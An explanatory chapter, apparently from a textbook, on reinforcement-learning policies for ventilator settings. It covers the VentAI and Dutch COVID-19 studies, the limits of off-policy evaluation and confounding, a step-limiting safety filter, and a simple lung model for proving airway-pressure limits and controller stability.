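A hospital ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe adequately. Doctors choose the volume of each breath (the tidal volume), the share of oxygen in the gas, and the pressure that remains in the lungs after breathing out (positive end-expiratory pressure, or PEEP), which keeps the lungs from collapsing. Large breaths and high pressures can injure the lungs, and too much oxygen is toxic. Researchers train and evaluate policies on records of past treatment because no hospital could let a policy learn by trying random settings on patients.

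Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) used this approach in an early study, *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*. Their policy, VentAI, learned from records of 11,943 periods of ventilation at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Every four hours, for up to three days, it received 44 measurements, assigned the patient to one of 650 states and chose among 343 combinations of the three settings. The reward was 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not.

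VentAI's policy had an estimated value of 83.3 on the Boston data and 84.1 on records from other American hospitals, compared with 51.1 for the doctors. It chose breaths of 5 to 7.5 millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight about three times as often as the doctors did, and oxygen above 55% much less often. Current guidelines also favour smaller breaths. Peine and colleagues acknowledge that doctors have since adopted such settings more widely, so a comparison with recent practice would probably show a smaller advantage.

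The size of the advantage also depends on how the doctors' score is obtained. On the Boston test data, the best version of the policy scored about 41 points more than the doctors when a learned model estimated their score, but only about 21 points more than their observed results. VentAI did not treat any patients in the study. In two example cases, the policy's choices earned estimated rewards of 96 and 98, although both patients had died. Nobody can tell from the records whether the policy's settings would have saved them.

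### Evaluation from past records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would have done from data collected under a different one. VentAI's evaluation used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have. For a patient with states s₁, s₂, … and treatments a₁, a₂, …, the weight is the product over all decisions

w = [π(a₁ | s₁)/μ(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂)/μ(a₂ | s₂)] × …

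Here π is the probability that the new policy chooses the treatment, and μ is the probability that the doctors do. The estimate is the average outcome with these weights.

The difficulty is that few patients receive much weight. The test set had 2,443 periods of ventilation and 36,225 decisions, or about 15 decisions per patient. If a policy picks a single treatment at each decision, and doctors have an independent 80% chance of agreeing with it each time, only about 3.5% of patients, or some 86, would have received the recommended treatment throughout.

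VentAI differed from the doctors more than that. According to the published counts, at least 42% of its decisions put the tidal volume in a different range from the doctors', so they agreed at most 58% of the time. If that agreement were spread evenly, we would expect fewer than one of the 2,443 patients to have been treated as the policy recommended from start to finish. Agreement is probably concentrated in certain patients, because doctors often left the settings alone, but the estimate would then depend mainly on those unusual patients.

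The records must also contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls this condition sequential exchangeability. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 50 look well to the doctor at the bedside and 50 look ill. The death rate is 10% among those who look well and 40% among those who look ill, whatever the oxygen setting. The doctors give high oxygen to 40 of those who look ill and 10 of those who look well, and low oxygen to the rest. In the high-oxygen group 17 of 50 patients die, and in the low-oxygen group 8 of 50. A policy trained on these records would learn that low oxygen halves mortality, although it has no effect.

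Data from more patients would not correct this error, because the estimate would converge on the wrong answer. Peine and colleagues recognise the problem and call for a prospective trial with a control group. They mention fitted Q evaluation as an alternative to importance sampling. This method trains a network to predict the new policy's long-term reward, which avoids the long product of ratios. But the network still has to predict the results of treatments that similar patients rarely received, and it can't recover information missing from the records.

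Even a perfect estimate would describe an average over patients like those in the data, so it would guarantee nothing about the next patient, who may have a rare disease or a blocked tube. A policy with a good average result can also harm a few patients while helping most, much as a building ventilation policy can meet a limit on average but exceed it on crowded days.

### Filtering the recommendations

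Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, tried to make such policies more trustworthy by restricting them and testing them more rigorously. They used data from 1,118 intensive-care admissions of COVID-19 patients in the Netherlands. The policies chose ranges of PEEP and oxygen every hour. The reward combined measures of gas exchange with later outcomes, including death and length of stay.

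A filter called "king-knight" lets the recommendation move by only one range at a time, like a king in chess, and also limits when the policy may recommend stopping ventilation. The limit on each change is guaranteed by construction, like the limits on commands at the cooling plants, but it does not establish that the resulting setting is safe. With four ranges of PEEP, a policy could go from the lowest to the highest in three hours. The filter can also delay a change that a patient needs immediately, and Roggeveen and colleagues note that doctors sometimes made better choices than the filter would allow.

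The researchers trained 69,120 models and evaluated each with and without the filter, which gave 138,240 policies. Of these, 17,182 scored well at first, but 44% of those no longer did well when re-evaluated with other weights on the two parts of the reward. Passing this test shows that a policy's apparent success doesn't depend on one choice of weights. It doesn't remove errors from missing information, since every evaluation used the same records.

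About 335 admissions were available for testing, so there were some 400 policies for every test patient. Testing so many policies also means that some will score well by chance, for the same reason that repeated testing weakens a statistical certificate. One model passed all the numerical tests but was biased against a particular combination of PEEP and high oxygen. The team found the bias by inspecting the model's estimates, and warned that it could rule the model out for clinical use.

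Evidence of how the algorithm affects patients would have to come from a clinical trial. A trial would need about 1,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 90-day mortality from 15.8%, the rate in the Boston records, to 12%. Even if a trial treated 300 patients without a serious injury from the ventilator, the true injury rate could still be 1%. Until such trials exist, Peine and colleagues want the algorithm only to suggest settings and the doctor to make the final decision.

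### Tracking airway pressure

Choosing settings is one control task on a ventilator. Another is adjusting the blower and valves many times a second so that the pressure in the patient's airway follows the chosen pattern. Methods for proving safety and stability apply much more directly to this second task, because it has a usable physical model and sensors can measure the result immediately.

A simple model treats the lungs as a balloon behind a narrow tube. Let P be the pressure that the ventilator applies and p the pressure inside the lungs, both measured above PEEP. The tube has resistance R, and the lungs have compliance C, the volume they take in per unit of pressure. Then

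RC dp/dt = P − p

Suppose the ventilator never applies more than 15 millibars (mbar), the limit that Peine and colleagues cite for the pressure that drives each breath. If p reaches 15 mbar, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so p cannot rise further. This is Nagumo's test again, and it holds for every positive R and C, so the engineer doesn't need to know how stiff the patient's lungs are. A learned controller can choose any pressure up to the cap. The proof fails if the patient coughs or tries to breathe, because the muscles then add a pressure that is not in the equation.

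The pressure limit does not ensure that the patient gets enough air. At 15 mbar, lungs with a compliance of 40 millilitres per mbar take in 600 millilitres. If the compliance falls to 20, they take in only 300, which may be too little to remove the CO2 the body produces.

If the ventilator fixes the volume instead, the pressure varies with the patient's compliance. A breath of 6 millilitres per kilogram is 420 millilitres for a patient with an ideal weight of 70 kg, and it requires 10.5 mbar at the higher compliance and 21 mbar at the lower one. A policy like VentAI, trained on volume-controlled ventilation, can therefore recommend a volume that guidelines support but that pushes the pressure over the limit in a patient with stiff lungs. A safety filter could cap the volume at 15 mbar times the compliance measured over the latest breaths, and alert the doctor when the cap leaves too little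 air.

A tracking controller also has to be stable. Suppose it changes the applied pressure at each step by K times the measured error, and the airway responds fully before the next step. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − K, so the error shrinks toward zero for any K between 0 and 2. If the measurement is one step old, the upper bound falls to 1. A long hose can cause such a delay, as slow fans do in the lecture room.

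Engineers can check these calculations on an artificial lung, a mechanical device with adjustable resistance and compliance. They can run thousands of breaths over the whole stated range and add leaks, coughs and sensor faults without risk to a patient. They can test whether the pressure follows its target this way, but not whether a patient would live longer with a different one.
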